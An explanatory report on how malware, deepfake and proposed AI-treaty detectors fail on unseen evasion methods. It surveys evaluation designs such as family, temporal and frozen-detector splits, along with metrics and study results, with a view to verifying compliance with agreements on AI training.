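# Detector failure on new evasion methods, from malware and deepfakes to AI treaty inspection

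## Detectors, new evasion methods and AI agreements

A detector is any procedure that labels a case as a violation or as normal. Examples include antivirus programs, filters for synthetic images and software that searches satellite photographs for missile sites. Most modern detectors are classifiers, which are statistical models that engineers train on examples of violations and normal cases. A detector trained on known attacks can do very well on similar attacks but miss an unseen technique, which is a method of attack or concealment with no examples in the training data.

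Computer security firms deal daily with detectors that miss new evasion methods, because criminals keep writing new malicious software. People who try to spot deepfakes face the same problem whenever a new image model comes out. It has recently become a concern for arms control too. Several research groups have proposed international agreements to limit the development of advanced AI, and inspectors would need ways to detect hidden data centres and undeclared training. A government that wanted to cheat could study those detection methods before trying to evade them.

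### From labelled examples to a verdict

Engineers build a classifier from cases that people have already labelled. For a spam filter, these are emails marked "spam" or "not spam". The engineers turn each email into a list of numbers, such as how often certain words occur or how many links it contains. A training program then repeatedly adjusts the classifier's internal settings until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The classifier can then score unlabelled emails, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. This procedure doesn't check how the classifier will score emails unlike the labelled ones.

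Somebody still has to choose the threshold, the score at which the filter counts an email as spam. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a teaching page for programmers, gives the example of two emails that score 0.99 and 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5 the filter flags both, and with 0.95 it flags only the first. The right threshold depends on how rare spam is and on whether it is worse to miss spam or to flag a legitimate email.

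At any given threshold, two rates describe how well a detector does:

- true positive rate = violations flagged ÷ all violations
- false positive rate = normal cases flagged ÷ all normal cases

Suppose an inspectorate tests a detector on four buildings that hold secret data centres and five ordinary warehouses. The data centres score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the warehouses score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags three of the four data centres, a true positive rate of 75%, and one of the five warehouses, a false positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 reduces the false positive rate to 0%, but the detector then flags only two data centres, a true positive rate of 50%.

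A third measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), covers all thresholds. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at each one. Google also describes the area as the chance that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen normal case. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs. The data centres at 0.9 and 0.8 outscore all five warehouses, the one at 0.6 outscores four, and the one at 0.3 outscores three. The violation therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

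Accuracy, the share of all cases that a detector labels correctly, is a poor guide when violations are rare. If 1% of cases are violations, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate but, as Google notes, useless. A high AUROC can also mislead because it summarizes performance across all thresholds, while inspectors have to work at one threshold and deal with the false alarms it produces. At a false positive rate of 1%, screening 10,000 ordinary buildings would lead to about 100 unnecessary visits.

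### Malware and synthetic images

The older way to detect malware is signature matching. An analyst takes a malicious program apart and picks out a distinctive feature, such as a run of bytes. The antivirus company sends that signature to its customers, whose software searches their files for it. The 2013 *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* from NIST, the US standards agency, rated this approach as highly effective against known malware but much less effective against customised malware. Toolkits on sale at the time let unskilled attackers send a different program to each victim.

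Learned detection uses a classifier instead of hand-picked signatures. Engineers train the classifier on large collections of harmful and harmless files, so it can flag a program that matches no signature but resembles earlier malware in many small ways. Commercial products combine both methods with hand-written rules of thumb. Resemblance is useful because malware tends to come in families, which are groups of programs that share code or origin. For *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) assembled a public collection of 3.2 million files and counted 6,787 families among the malicious ones. Twelve families supplied about a third of the malicious files, while 3,124 families had five examples or fewer. A classifier's average score on such a collection mostly reflects how well it detects the large families, so a good score gives little idea of how well it would detect a new one.

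"Zero-day" has two meanings in this field. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not know about and so has had zero days to repair. Zero-day malware is a malicious program that nobody has yet taught a detector to recognise. It need not use an unknown flaw, and may instead trick people into opening it. Detector failure concerns zero-day malware, and Joyce and colleagues collected an approximate sample of it. The sample contains 6,315 files that none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on the scanning service VirusTotal flagged at first, but that at least five unrelated products flagged in a scan a month or more later.

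Generators play the role in deepfake detection that malware families play in malware detection. A generator is a model that produces synthetic images, video or audio. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), two networks train against each other. One makes images, and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an image remains. An autoregressive model builds an image piece by piece, predicting each piece from those before it. Engineers usually train a detector on real photographs and the output of generators available at the time. A generator released the next year is therefore an unseen technique, even if its makers did not intend to evade detection.

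Distribution shift is the general term for a difference between the data used to develop a detector and the data it processes in use. Malware researchers call this shift concept drift when it happens over time.

### What an AI agreement might limit

No agreement of this kind is in force, but several have been proposed. Most proposals focus on computing power, because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps of a computation) and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. For comparison, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The draft treaty would also ban keeping more than 16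 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a milder agreement, under which the United States and China could train freely if each declared its large runs in advance and let the other monitor them. Some proposals would also restrict research itself, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms that might help to check compliance.

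Research aside, inspectors would be looking for a forbidden training run in a known data centre, an undeclared data centre, or chips diverted between the factory and their declared location. A classifier might use measurements of power use or network traffic to label a job as training or as ordinary use of a finished model. Another might search satellite images for undeclared sites. To detect diverted chips, inspectors would compare production and sales records with the chips they count on site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sorts the main sources of evidence into six verification layers, which range from security features inside the chips to whistleblowers.

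*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a small test of a classifier by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. The classifier found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s draw, but missed all four smaller ones. Cooling equipment explains much of the difference. A 10-megawatt site needs large chillers or cooling towers, which look out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with the sort of air conditioning found on many shops and offices.

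### Methods agreed first, concealment designed afterwards

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that those results assume nobody is trying to hide the building. If somebody is, they cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. They list active concealment among the questions that need more research.

Treaties add another difficulty by restricting the methods inspectors can use. Negotiators decide in advance what inspectors may measure, where, and how often. They bargain hard over these terms because access that demonstrates compliance can also expose secrets. Daley describes the talks in early 1963 on a complete ban on nuclear tests, in which the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both figures reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept, rather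 than a seismologist's calculations. The treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, the only category that required intrusive inspection.

Once an AI agreement is signed, every party knows which inspection methods it specifies. A state that decides to cheat can take its time looking for a form of concealment that the detectors don't cover. The inspectors have a frozen detector, one that nobody changes after a fixed date.

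A state may also have helped build the detector it wants to evade, whereas criminals have no part in writing antivirus software. Rival governments might each insist on helping to build the monitoring equipment, because neither would trust a device that the other had built alone. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which concerns tamper-resistant devices that would check what AI chips are doing, warns that a state could use that role to introduce subtle weaknesses, which might be very hard to guard against.

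The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets the parties change its limits on training after it takes effect, and negotiators could write a similar procedure for inspection methods. Analysts can also study a possible hiding place before anyone is known to have used it to conceal AI training. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), for example, examines whether training on the necessary scale is feasible on the seabed and whether heat, sound or images would reveal the site. But changing an inspection method may require the consent of a state that inspectors have begun to doubt, and analysts can study only the hiding places they have thought of.

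### Few violations, and a state behind them

Treaty monitoring differs from commercial detection in two respects, and both make the lessons of malware and deepfakes look optimistic.

A detector for violations of an AI agreement would have few examples to learn from. Joyce and colleagues had 1.6 million malicious files, but an AI agreement might see only a handful of serious breaches in its lifetime, and none before it begins. Few examples can be enough. In an older project, Marcum, Davis and colleagues trained an image classifier on fewer than 100 surface-to-air missile sites in China, reached an average accuracy of 98.2%, and ran it over some 19.6 million image tiles from the country's southeast. However, those were real sites of a known type. To build a detector for secret AI training centres, engineers would have to use openly built data centres or staged exercises, and hope that real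 secret centres looked similar.

The scarcity of examples also makes test results unreliable. With only two test cases, a detector that catches half of all violations has a one in four chance of catching both, and its builders would then report a true positive rate of 100%.

Malware analysts tend to find out what they missed, as they did with the 6,315 evasive files once antivirus companies began to detect them. But if inspectors miss a hidden data centre, they keep counting the building as normal, and the wrong label may end up in the training data for the next detector. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that classifying a chip's activity from power use alone would be difficult against a determined state. For known data centres, they see temporary access to the code as a partial remedy, because it would give inspectors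 correctly labelled examples from the machines they are monitoring.

The other difference is the evader's budget. Scher and Thiergart consider a scenario in which states spend billions of dollars on a forbidden AI project and perhaps billions more on defeating verification. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes covert operations with hundreds of specialised staff. Spending on this scale makes the data that the detector's builders do have less useful. Companies run their data centres as they do partly to save money, and Scher and Thiergart caution against assuming that a state would have to do the same. A classifier trained on commercial sites learns to recognise commercial practices, which a government can afford to abandon.

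Inspectors have an advantage that antivirus companies lack. A malware author can easily alter a program and try again the next day, but a large secret training run, however well funded, needs chips, electricity and people, and very few factories make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that public research has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for, which roughly limits the size of the largest possible hidden cluster. That limit is high, given that the draft treaty would allow only 16 chips outside monitored facilities. Still, the concentration of supply is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret buildings.

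Much of the equipment for closer monitoring does not yet exist in a form that would withstand such an opponent. Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to get around the chip-based layers until research has advanced substantially. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published in late November, still describes the available mechanisms as varying in maturity. If an agreement were signed soon, inspectors would depend heavily on satellites, informants, interviews and in-person visits.

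## Testing a detector on techniques it has not seen

Researchers cannot test a detector on a concealment method that does not exist yet, but they can approximate this by withholding some known methods from the training data and testing the detector on those. How much they learn depends on how they divide the data. The main designs, from most lenient to most demanding, are a random split, a split that leaves out a whole family or generator, a split by date, and a frozen detector tested on material collected later.

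### Random splits

In a random split, researchers shuffle their labelled cases, train the detector on most of them and test it on the rest. In a common version, ten-fold cross-validation, they divide the data into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, and repeat until every part has served as the test. A random split gives a fair estimate of how the detector will perform if future cases come from the same mix as the collected ones.

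Malware doesn't meet that condition because members of a family share code. If a family has five files in the collection and one lands in the test part, each of the other four has roughly a 10% chance of landing there too. The chance that all four do, leaving no relative in the training data, is about 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018), a study of how to evaluate Android malware detectors, points out that a detector in use will meet new families with no relatives in its training data. Shuffling also mixes up the dates, so a detector may train on malware from 2016 and then get credit for recognising malware from 2014.

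### Leaving out a family or a generator

The simplest remedy is to keep all members of a family on the same side of the split. Patel, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Small Effect Sizes in Malware Detection?*, did this with 184 families of Windows malware. They first trained a classifier on each family alone and tested it on all the others to see how well the training carried over. They then built easy, medium and hard splits, each with ten families for training and ten different ones for testing. XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, was 99.64% accurate on an ordinary split, 99.08% on the easy splits and 72.80% on the hard ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

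Leaving out families can therefore lower the score by half a percentage point or by 27 points, depending on which families the researchers choose. Patel and colleagues deliberately chose hard ones to make improvements visible on their benchmark, so 72.80% is not a forecast for the next family to appear. But the worst result may matter more to an inspectorate than the average, because a state that knows the detector will look for the evasion method it detects worst.

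*TalkingHeadBench* (Xiong, Patel and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to deepfakes that make a portrait appear to speak. The benchmark uses three test protocols because a detector can fail on unfamiliar faces as well as on unfamiliar generators. The first tests the detector on new people with familiar generators, the second leaves one generator at a time out of training, and the third does both.

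A held-out generator may closely resemble one in the training data. The benchmark counts the audio-driven and video-driven versions of a program called AniPortrait as separate generators, so when the researchers hold out one, the detector still trains on the other. The detector may also train on generators newer than the one held out.

### Splitting by date

Sorting the data by date prevents a detector from learning from the future. Pendlebury and colleagues set three conditions for a realistic test:

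1. All training files are older than all test files.
2. Within each test period, the malicious and benign files come from the same stretch of time.
3. The share of malware in the test data matches the share in real use.

The second condition prevents the classifier from learning to separate apps by age instead of malice. If the benign apps are newer than the malicious ones, for example, it can tell them apart by which Android functions they call. This usually inflates the score, but *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study covering 259,230 apps, found that mismatched periods could also push a classifier's score below its realistic level.

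The third condition matters because malware researchers usually report an F1 score, which depends on how common malware is. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, another name for the true positive rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A detector's F1 score depends on the share of malicious files in the test set. Suppose a detector flags 80% of malicious files and 5% of benign ones. If 100 of 1,000 files are malicious, it raises 80 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so its precision (the share of alarms that are correct) is 64% and its F1 is 0.71. If 900 of the 1,000 are malicious, the same detector raises 720 correct alarms and 5 false ones, and its F1 rises to 0.89. Pendlebury and colleagues test with 10% malware, in line with estimates for Android at the time. If treaty inspectors used a detector with the same error rates, and perhaps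 one site in 1,000 had a violation, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct.

One well-known Android classifier had an F1 of 0.91 in cross-validation and 0.58 when the test met all three conditions. Malware researchers still use these conditions, for example in *DRMD* (2025), but a classifier's score can still depend on the dataset when they are met. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared two datasets that met the conditions and covered the same years, 2014 to 2018. All five classifiers tested did better on one dataset than on the other.

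The labels may be part of the explanation. The easier dataset labeled an app as malware only if at least 15 antivirus products flagged it, while the harder one required four. A higher threshold tends to exclude malware that most products miss. Dates can also be unreliable. The harder dataset was ordered by the date stored inside each app, which Chow and colleagues warn attackers can easily change.

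Researchers can test synthetic-image detectors on generators released after the ones used for training. *AI-GenBench* (Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2025) sorts 36 generators, released between March 2017 and August 2024, by release date and divides them into nine windows of four. It trains a detector on the first window and tests it on the second, then adds the second to the training data and tests on the third, and so on until the ninth. It ranks detectors by their average score over these eight tests.

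The detector gets new training data before every test, so the average shows how well a regularly updated detector handles only the next four generators. A detector fixed by treaty might have to handle many more. The windows also differ in length because each holds a set number of generators. One covers only November and December 2021, while the last runs from July 2023 to August 2024.

### Freezing the detector

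Researchers who split old data by date already have the later cases, so they may adjust a detector until it does well on them, even without meaning to. The most demanding design rules this out by having engineers finalize the detector and its threshold before anyone collects the test material, ideally from real use.

Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) come fairly close to this in *EXE-Bench*. They trained 30 Windows malware detectors on the same files, in most cases setting the threshold for a false positive rate of 1%. They then ran the detectors unchanged on a dataset collected five years later, in four-month periods. Keeping the old threshold matters because benign software also changes, so a threshold that once gave 1% false alarms may later give more. However, both datasets existed before the study began. In a stricter trial, researchers would deposit a copy of the detector with an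 outside body before anyone gathered the test cases.

A drawback of material from real use is that somebody has to find out which cases were violations. A frozen-detector test of treaty inspection would require staging violations or waiting a long time for defectors and leaked documents to reveal real ones.

### Scores over time

A test that covers several periods gives a series of scores. To compare detectors by a single number, Pendlebury and colleagues introduced the area under time (AUT):

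AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(k) + f(k+1)]/2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1

Here N is the number of test periods and f(k) is the score, such as F1, in period k. The formula averages each pair of neighbouring scores and then averages the results. If F1 is 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50 in four successive periods, the pairs average 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55, and AUT is their average, 0.70.

A detector that stayed at 0.70 throughout would have the same AUT, and so would one that improved from 0.50 to 0.90. Anyone who plans to rely on a frozen detector for years needs to see the whole series, especially the final scores. Ponte and colleagues add that AUT ignores how many cases each period contains, so they weight each score by that number. If the four periods in the example had 100, 100, 100 and 700 files, the weighted score would be 0.58. A single choice of dates for the training and test data can also happen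 to suit a detector, which Chow and colleagues call temporal luck.

*Revisiting Deepfake Detection* (Fontana, Diko and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of how well a detector works on generators that did not exist when it was trained. The measure, called forward-transfer AUC, takes the detector as it stood at time t and averages its AUROC over the datasets released after t. For example, a detector trained up to 2021 that scored 0.70 on a 2023 dataset and 0.54 on a 2024 dataset would have a forward-transfer AUC of 0.62. In the paper's simulations, the average stayed near 0.5, the level of guessing.

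That result reflects changes in subject matter as well as new generators, because the six datasets include face swaps, videos gathered from the internet and general images. The last dataset comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which also produced some of the images in the fifth. If a detector trained on those earlier images does badly on the last dataset, an unfamiliar generator cannot be the reason.

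### AUROC and fixed thresholds

Forward-transfer AUC also shares a weakness of AUROC, which measures only whether violations score higher than normal cases. For example, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 might give real photographs scores around 0.1 and images from known generators scores around 0.9. If images from a new generator all score 0.4, they outscore every real photograph, so the AUROC is 1, but the detector flags none of them. An engineer with labelled examples from the new generator could lower the threshold, but inspectors who do not know that the generator exists would have no reason to.

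Two detectors in AI-GenBench showed a similar pattern on a smaller scale. On unseen generators, one had a higher average AUROC than the other, 0.942 against 0.920, but labelled slightly fewer images correctly, 84.1% against 85.3%.

AUROC also gives most of its weight to false positive rates that no inspectorate could tolerate. Rates below 0.1% take up one thousandth of the width of the ROC graph, so a detector that caught nothing in that range could still have an AUROC of 0.999. Xiong and colleagues therefore also report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%. In their hardest protocol, with audio-driven AniPortrait held out, the detectors DeepFake-Adapter and TALL both had AUROCs that round to 1.00, but at a false positive rate of 0.1%, TALL caught 99% of the fakes and DeepFake-Adapter only 16%.

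The 16% figure is noisy. Xiong and colleagues selected 1,600 real videos for their protocols, and 0.1% of 1,600 is fewer than two, so one or two odd videos can determine where the threshold falls. As a rough guide, testers need about 3,000 normal cases with no false alarms to be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below 0.1%. If testers set the threshold from the test results, as is usual for this measure, they have not tested a threshold fixed in advance.

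### How often will the next case be new?

Even a good test on unseen families does not tell a security team how often it will meet one. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked out a way to estimate this kind of probability while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains the problem with an urn of coloured balls. After drawing some of them, how likely is it that the next one will have a new colour? The Good-Turing estimate is:

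chance that the next case is from an unseen family ≈ families seen exactly once ÷ all cases in the sample

If 40 families appear exactly once in a sample of 1,000 malicious files, the estimated chance that the next file belongs to an unseen family is 40 ÷ 1,000, or 4%. The one file from each of these families would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 999 files, and these 40 files make up 4% of the sample.

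By this estimate, unseen families have little effect on an average score. A detector that catches 95% of files from known families and 30% of files from unseen ones would have an overall true positive rate of 0.96 × 95% + 0.04 × 30% = 92.4%.

Small samples make the estimate unstable. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model answers the same question 15 times, and three of its answers occur only once. The estimate is 3 ÷ 15 = 20%, close to the true value of 21%. If four of the 15 answers had occurred only once, the estimate would have been 27%.

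An opponent can break a more basic assumption. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) treats cases as independent draws from a single unknown distribution. Even under that assumption, *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator is reliable for every possible distribution. Malware collections do not meet it, because a family that nobody has detected never enters the count. A sample of 1,000 files can contain 40 families with one file each while another family, which no product flags, infects thousands of machines.

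Attackers who learn which families the detectors recognise can also stop using them. The chance that the next file is new then approaches 100%, whatever the estimate from the old sample. Attackers could lower that estimate from 4% to 0.4%, without making anyone safer, by adding another 9,000 files from well-known families to the collection. A new AI agreement would have no sample from which to make an estimate.

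### Checking a claimed accuracy figure

Someone who is offered a detector with "99% accuracy" can ask:

- Which families, generators or concealment methods did the testers keep out of the training data, and what was the worst result among them?
- Was all the training data older than the test data, and could an opponent have falsified the dates?
- Did anyone adjust the detector or its threshold after seeing the test cases?
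- What are the true and false positive rates at the threshold that inspectors will use, and how many normal cases did the testers try?
- How common were violations in the test, compared with real life?
- If every detector had missed a violation, how would the testers have known?
- How did the detector do in the last period of the test?
- Did anyone who knew how the detector works try to evade it?

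## How malware detectors fare against later malware

Malware researchers can run demanding tests on real data because they have large collections of malicious and harmless programs labeled by date. The results range from almost no loss of performance after three months to severe failure after four years. They depend heavily on the platform, how researchers assembled the collection, and how hard the malware's developers tried to avoid detection.

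### Four years of Android apps

For the extended version of TESSERACT, Pendlebury and colleagues trained two Android malware classifiers, Drebin and DeepDrebin, on apps from 2014 and ran them unchanged on apps from 2015 to 2018. About 10% of the apps were malicious. Both classifiers use the same features of an app, such as the permissions it requests and the Android functions it calls. Drebin gives each feature a weight and flags an app if the weights of its features add up to a high enough total. DeepDrebin feeds the features into a neural network, which can also respond to combinations of them.

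The classifiers had F1 scores of 0.85 and 0.84 in ten-fold cross-validation, which mixes samples from different years. Their scores averaged 0.50 and 0.49 over the four later years. The table shows the average F1 for each quarter and year.

| Classifier | Year | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 2015 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Drebin | 2016 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
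| Drebin | 2017 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Drebin | 2018 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| DeepDrebin | 2015 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| DeepDrebin | 2016 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| DeepDrebin | 2017 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| DeepDrebin | 2018 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

Both classifiers partly recovered during 2017, but by the last quarter of 2018 their scores had fallen to 0.14 and 0.13. The figures for late 2016 are less reliable because the collection has unusually few apps from those months.

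Chow and colleagues tested the same two classifiers on what appears to be the same collection, but retrained them on each successive year's apps. The versions trained on apps from 2017 averaged 0.80 and 0.82 on apps from 2018, about twice the scores of the versions trained on apps from 2014, so harder malware in 2018 does not explain the drop.

Most of the errors were missed malware. Over the four years Drebin missed 13,251 malicious apps, roughly two thirds of the total, and wrongly flagged 3,201 harmless ones, fewer than 2%. In the first two years its precision averaged 0.85, but its true positive rate averaged only 0.49. Someone who checked only the alarms would have found most of them correct and had little reason to suspect that Drebin was missing about half the malware.

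Raising the share of malware in the training data can make a frozen detector more sensitive, but it also makes the detector wrongly flag more harmless apps. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained Drebin on data that was 95% malware, it missed 5,878 malicious apps instead of 13,251, but it wrongly flagged 48,891 harmless ones, about a quarter of the harmless apps in the test. A more moderate share, which they chose using only the training data, raised Drebin's average F1 from 0.50 to 0.51.

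The neural network, DeepDrebin, did not hold up better over time either. It led slightly over the first two years, 0.64 to 0.61, but fell behind in the next two. An earlier version of the study, with a shorter test period, had suggested that deep learning was more robust.

Windows programs and PDF files seem to change more slowly than Android apps. Pendlebury and colleagues trained a Windows classifier on files from the first three months of 2017, and its F1 averaged 0.80 over the following 21 months. The two Android classifiers averaged about 0.64 over their first 21 months. A classifier for malicious PDFs, trained on four weeks of files from 2012, averaged 0.97 over the next ten weeks, compared with 0.75 and 0.72 for the Android classifiers in their first quarter.

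These comparisons are rough. About 37% of the Windows files were malicious, which raises F1, and a file counted as malware only if at least 40 antivirus products flagged it. That rule leaves out most malware that is hard to detect. But the collection's creators deliberately added more elusive malware to the files from 2018, and the classifier's score fell at the start of that year. For PDFs, ten weeks may be too short for much to change.

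### The same classifiers on other collections

The size of the decline also depends on the collection. In a study first released as *Breaking Out from the Tesseract*, Chow and colleagues compared two Android collections, APIGraph and Transcendent. Transcendent has the same size and dates as the collection Pendlebury and colleagues used. Chow and colleagues trained five classifiers on one year of apps, tested them on the next, and averaged the results over several pairs of years. They then built a third collection from apps published on Google Play between 2021 and 2023. Average F1 scores were as follows.

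| Classifier | APIGraph | Transcendent | Google Play, 2021–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCC | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Drebin | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| RAMDA | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| MalScan | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.35 |

HCC, the strongest of the five, scored 0.91 on the following year's malware in one collection and 0.46 in another, so a vendor and a sceptic could truthfully quote very different results. The choice of years also matters within a single collection. On Transcendent, MalScan scored 0.42 when trained on 2015 data and tested on 2016 data, but 0.83 when trained on 2017 and tested on 2018, where it beat all the other classifiers.

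Turnover in malware families probably explains part of the gap between the two older collections. In Transcendent, families that were absent in 2014 steadily replaced the older ones, while APIGraph shows no clear trend. Label strictness seems to matter less. When Chow and colleagues rebuilt APIGraph with malware that at least four antivirus products had flagged, instead of 15, HCC's average over the test period fell only from 0.84 to 0.83. It fell to 0.77 when they accepted apps that only two products had flagged.

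The source of the apps can matter far more. APIGraph's harmless apps come almost entirely from Google Play, and most of its malware comes from an archive called VirusShare. To test the effect of such a mismatch, Chow and colleagues trained HCC on harmless apps from Google Play and malware from other app stores. It scored 0.94 on new apps from the same sources. When they swapped the sources, taking harmless apps from the other stores and malware from Google Play, it scored 0.08, evidently because it had learned to tell the stores apart. Flagging every app in that test would have scored 0.18.

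Inspectors could repeat this mistake by training a detector on ordinary buildings photographed by one satellite and staged violations photographed by another. The detector's test results would look excellent as long as the test images came from the same two satellites.

Scores can drop sharply without any such mismatch. HCC scored 0.81 when its training and test apps both came from Google Play, but 0.26 when it was trained on the same apps and tested on apps from other stores. That drop was larger than Drebin's between 2015 and 2018, even though it involved no passage of time.

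Such problems are common. Chow and colleagues examined 42 Android malware datasets and found that 40 broke at least three of their five recommendations, which cover dates, repeated time splits, app stores, labels and sample size. The low scores on the 2021–2023 apps come from a dataset that follows all five. These scores suggest that the older headline figures were too high for current use, but they don't isolate how much harder recent malware has become to detect, because the labels and the mix of stores also changed.

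### Evasive files and new families

In EMBER2024, Joyce and colleagues separated the effects of time, new malware families and deliberate evasion, which a long test mixes together. They collected the same number of files every week for 64 weeks, from September 2023 to December 2024. The files include Windows and Linux programs, Android apps and PDFs. The first 52 weeks supplied 2,626,000 training files, and the last 12 supplied 606,000 test files, half of them malicious.

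Their classifier combines many decision trees and examines files without running them. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 94.48% of the malicious test files. Joyce and colleagues conclude that it withstands several weeks of drift, which challenges the usual expectation that malware detectors begin to fail quickly. The result is consistent with the Android record, where Drebin's score also stayed nearly level for nine months before it fell.

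Joyce and colleagues then replaced the ordinary malware in the test with their "challenge" set, the 6,315 files that every product on VirusTotal had missed at first. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve (PR AUC), which averages precision over all true positive rates. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores the fraction of test files that are malware. PR AUC fell from 0.997 to 0.572.

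Part of this fall occurred because malware made up half of the ordinary test but only 2% of the challenge test, which lowers precision. AUROC does not depend on the mix of files, but it also fell, from 0.997 to 0.954. This means the chance that a harmless file looks more suspicious than a malicious one rose from about 0.3% to 4.6%.

The age of the files cannot explain this, because the challenge set covers all 64 weeks, including the year of training data. Joyce and colleagues removed near-duplicates from the training data only within each week, so the classifier may have trained on files very similar to some in the challenge set. It did poorly on the same files as the commercial products, although it was not used to select them. Scores for classifiers trained on a single file type ranged from 0.85 for programs written for Microsoft's .NET platform to 0.24 for Android apps.

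New families were much easier to detect. The test period contains 2,709 files from 75 families that each have at least ten files in that period and none in the training data. When these were mixed with the 303,000 harmless test files, the PR AUC was 0.899. Joyce and colleagues interpret this as a clear loss of performance on new families, but malware made up less than 1% of the files in this test, so some drop from 0.997 was to be expected anyway.

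The score limits how large the loss could have been. At a false positive rate of 1%, the classifier raises 3,030 false alarms. Any new-family file it misses at that rate ranks below all 3,030 of those harmless files, where precision is at most 2,709 ÷ (2,709 + 3,030), or 47%. PR AUC is roughly the average of the precision at each malicious file. If caught files count for at most 1 and missed files for at most 0.47, the classifier must have caught at least 81% of the malicious files to average 0.899. The loss compared with ordinary malware was therefore at most about 14 percentage points, and may have been zero.

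New malware is not necessarily hard to detect. A new family's developers may reuse common methods or make little effort to hide it, whereas the challenge files all got past about 70 products. A state that designs its concealment around a published inspection method would produce cases more like the challenge files.

Identifying the kind of malware proved much harder than detecting it. A separate classifier, trained to assign each file to one of 2,358 malware families, was right for 68% of files. On average, it correctly labelled only 40% of the files in each family, because it did poorly on the many small families. Classifiers that predicted a file's behaviour did worse still, with an average F1 of 0.13 over 92 kinds of behaviour.

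### Commercial products without updates

Commercial antivirus products combine several kinds of detection, so they might detect later malware better than a single research classifier does. AV-Comparatives, an Austrian testing laboratory, used to check this every year by freezing the products' updates and running them on malware that appeared afterwards.

In AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test August 2011* (2011), twelve products kept the updates they had on 12 August and scanned 9,003 malicious files that appeared over the following eight days. They caught between 41.4% and 67.6% of them. The product that caught the most also raised the most false alarms, 104, while Microsoft's caught 48.7% and raised one.

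Later tests were closer to real use because testers ran any file a product did not recognise, to see whether the product would block its behaviour. Thirteen products stopped between 57% and 98% of 1,200 new files in the *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2014* (2014), and twelve stopped between 47% and 99% of 1,463 in the *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2015* (2016). Bitdefender came first both times, with few false alarms. Other products were less consistent. Microsoft's fell from 75% to 53% in a year, although the method stayed the same.

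Participation was voluntary, which probably raised the average detection rate. In 2011 eight companies declined, including Symantec, McAfee and Sophos, and AV-Comparatives suspected that many of the missing products would have done poorly. The choice of files probably lowered the rate. The testers chose malware that had become widespread, and a file that most products block from the start is less likely to spread, so the selection favoured malware that had already got past some defences.

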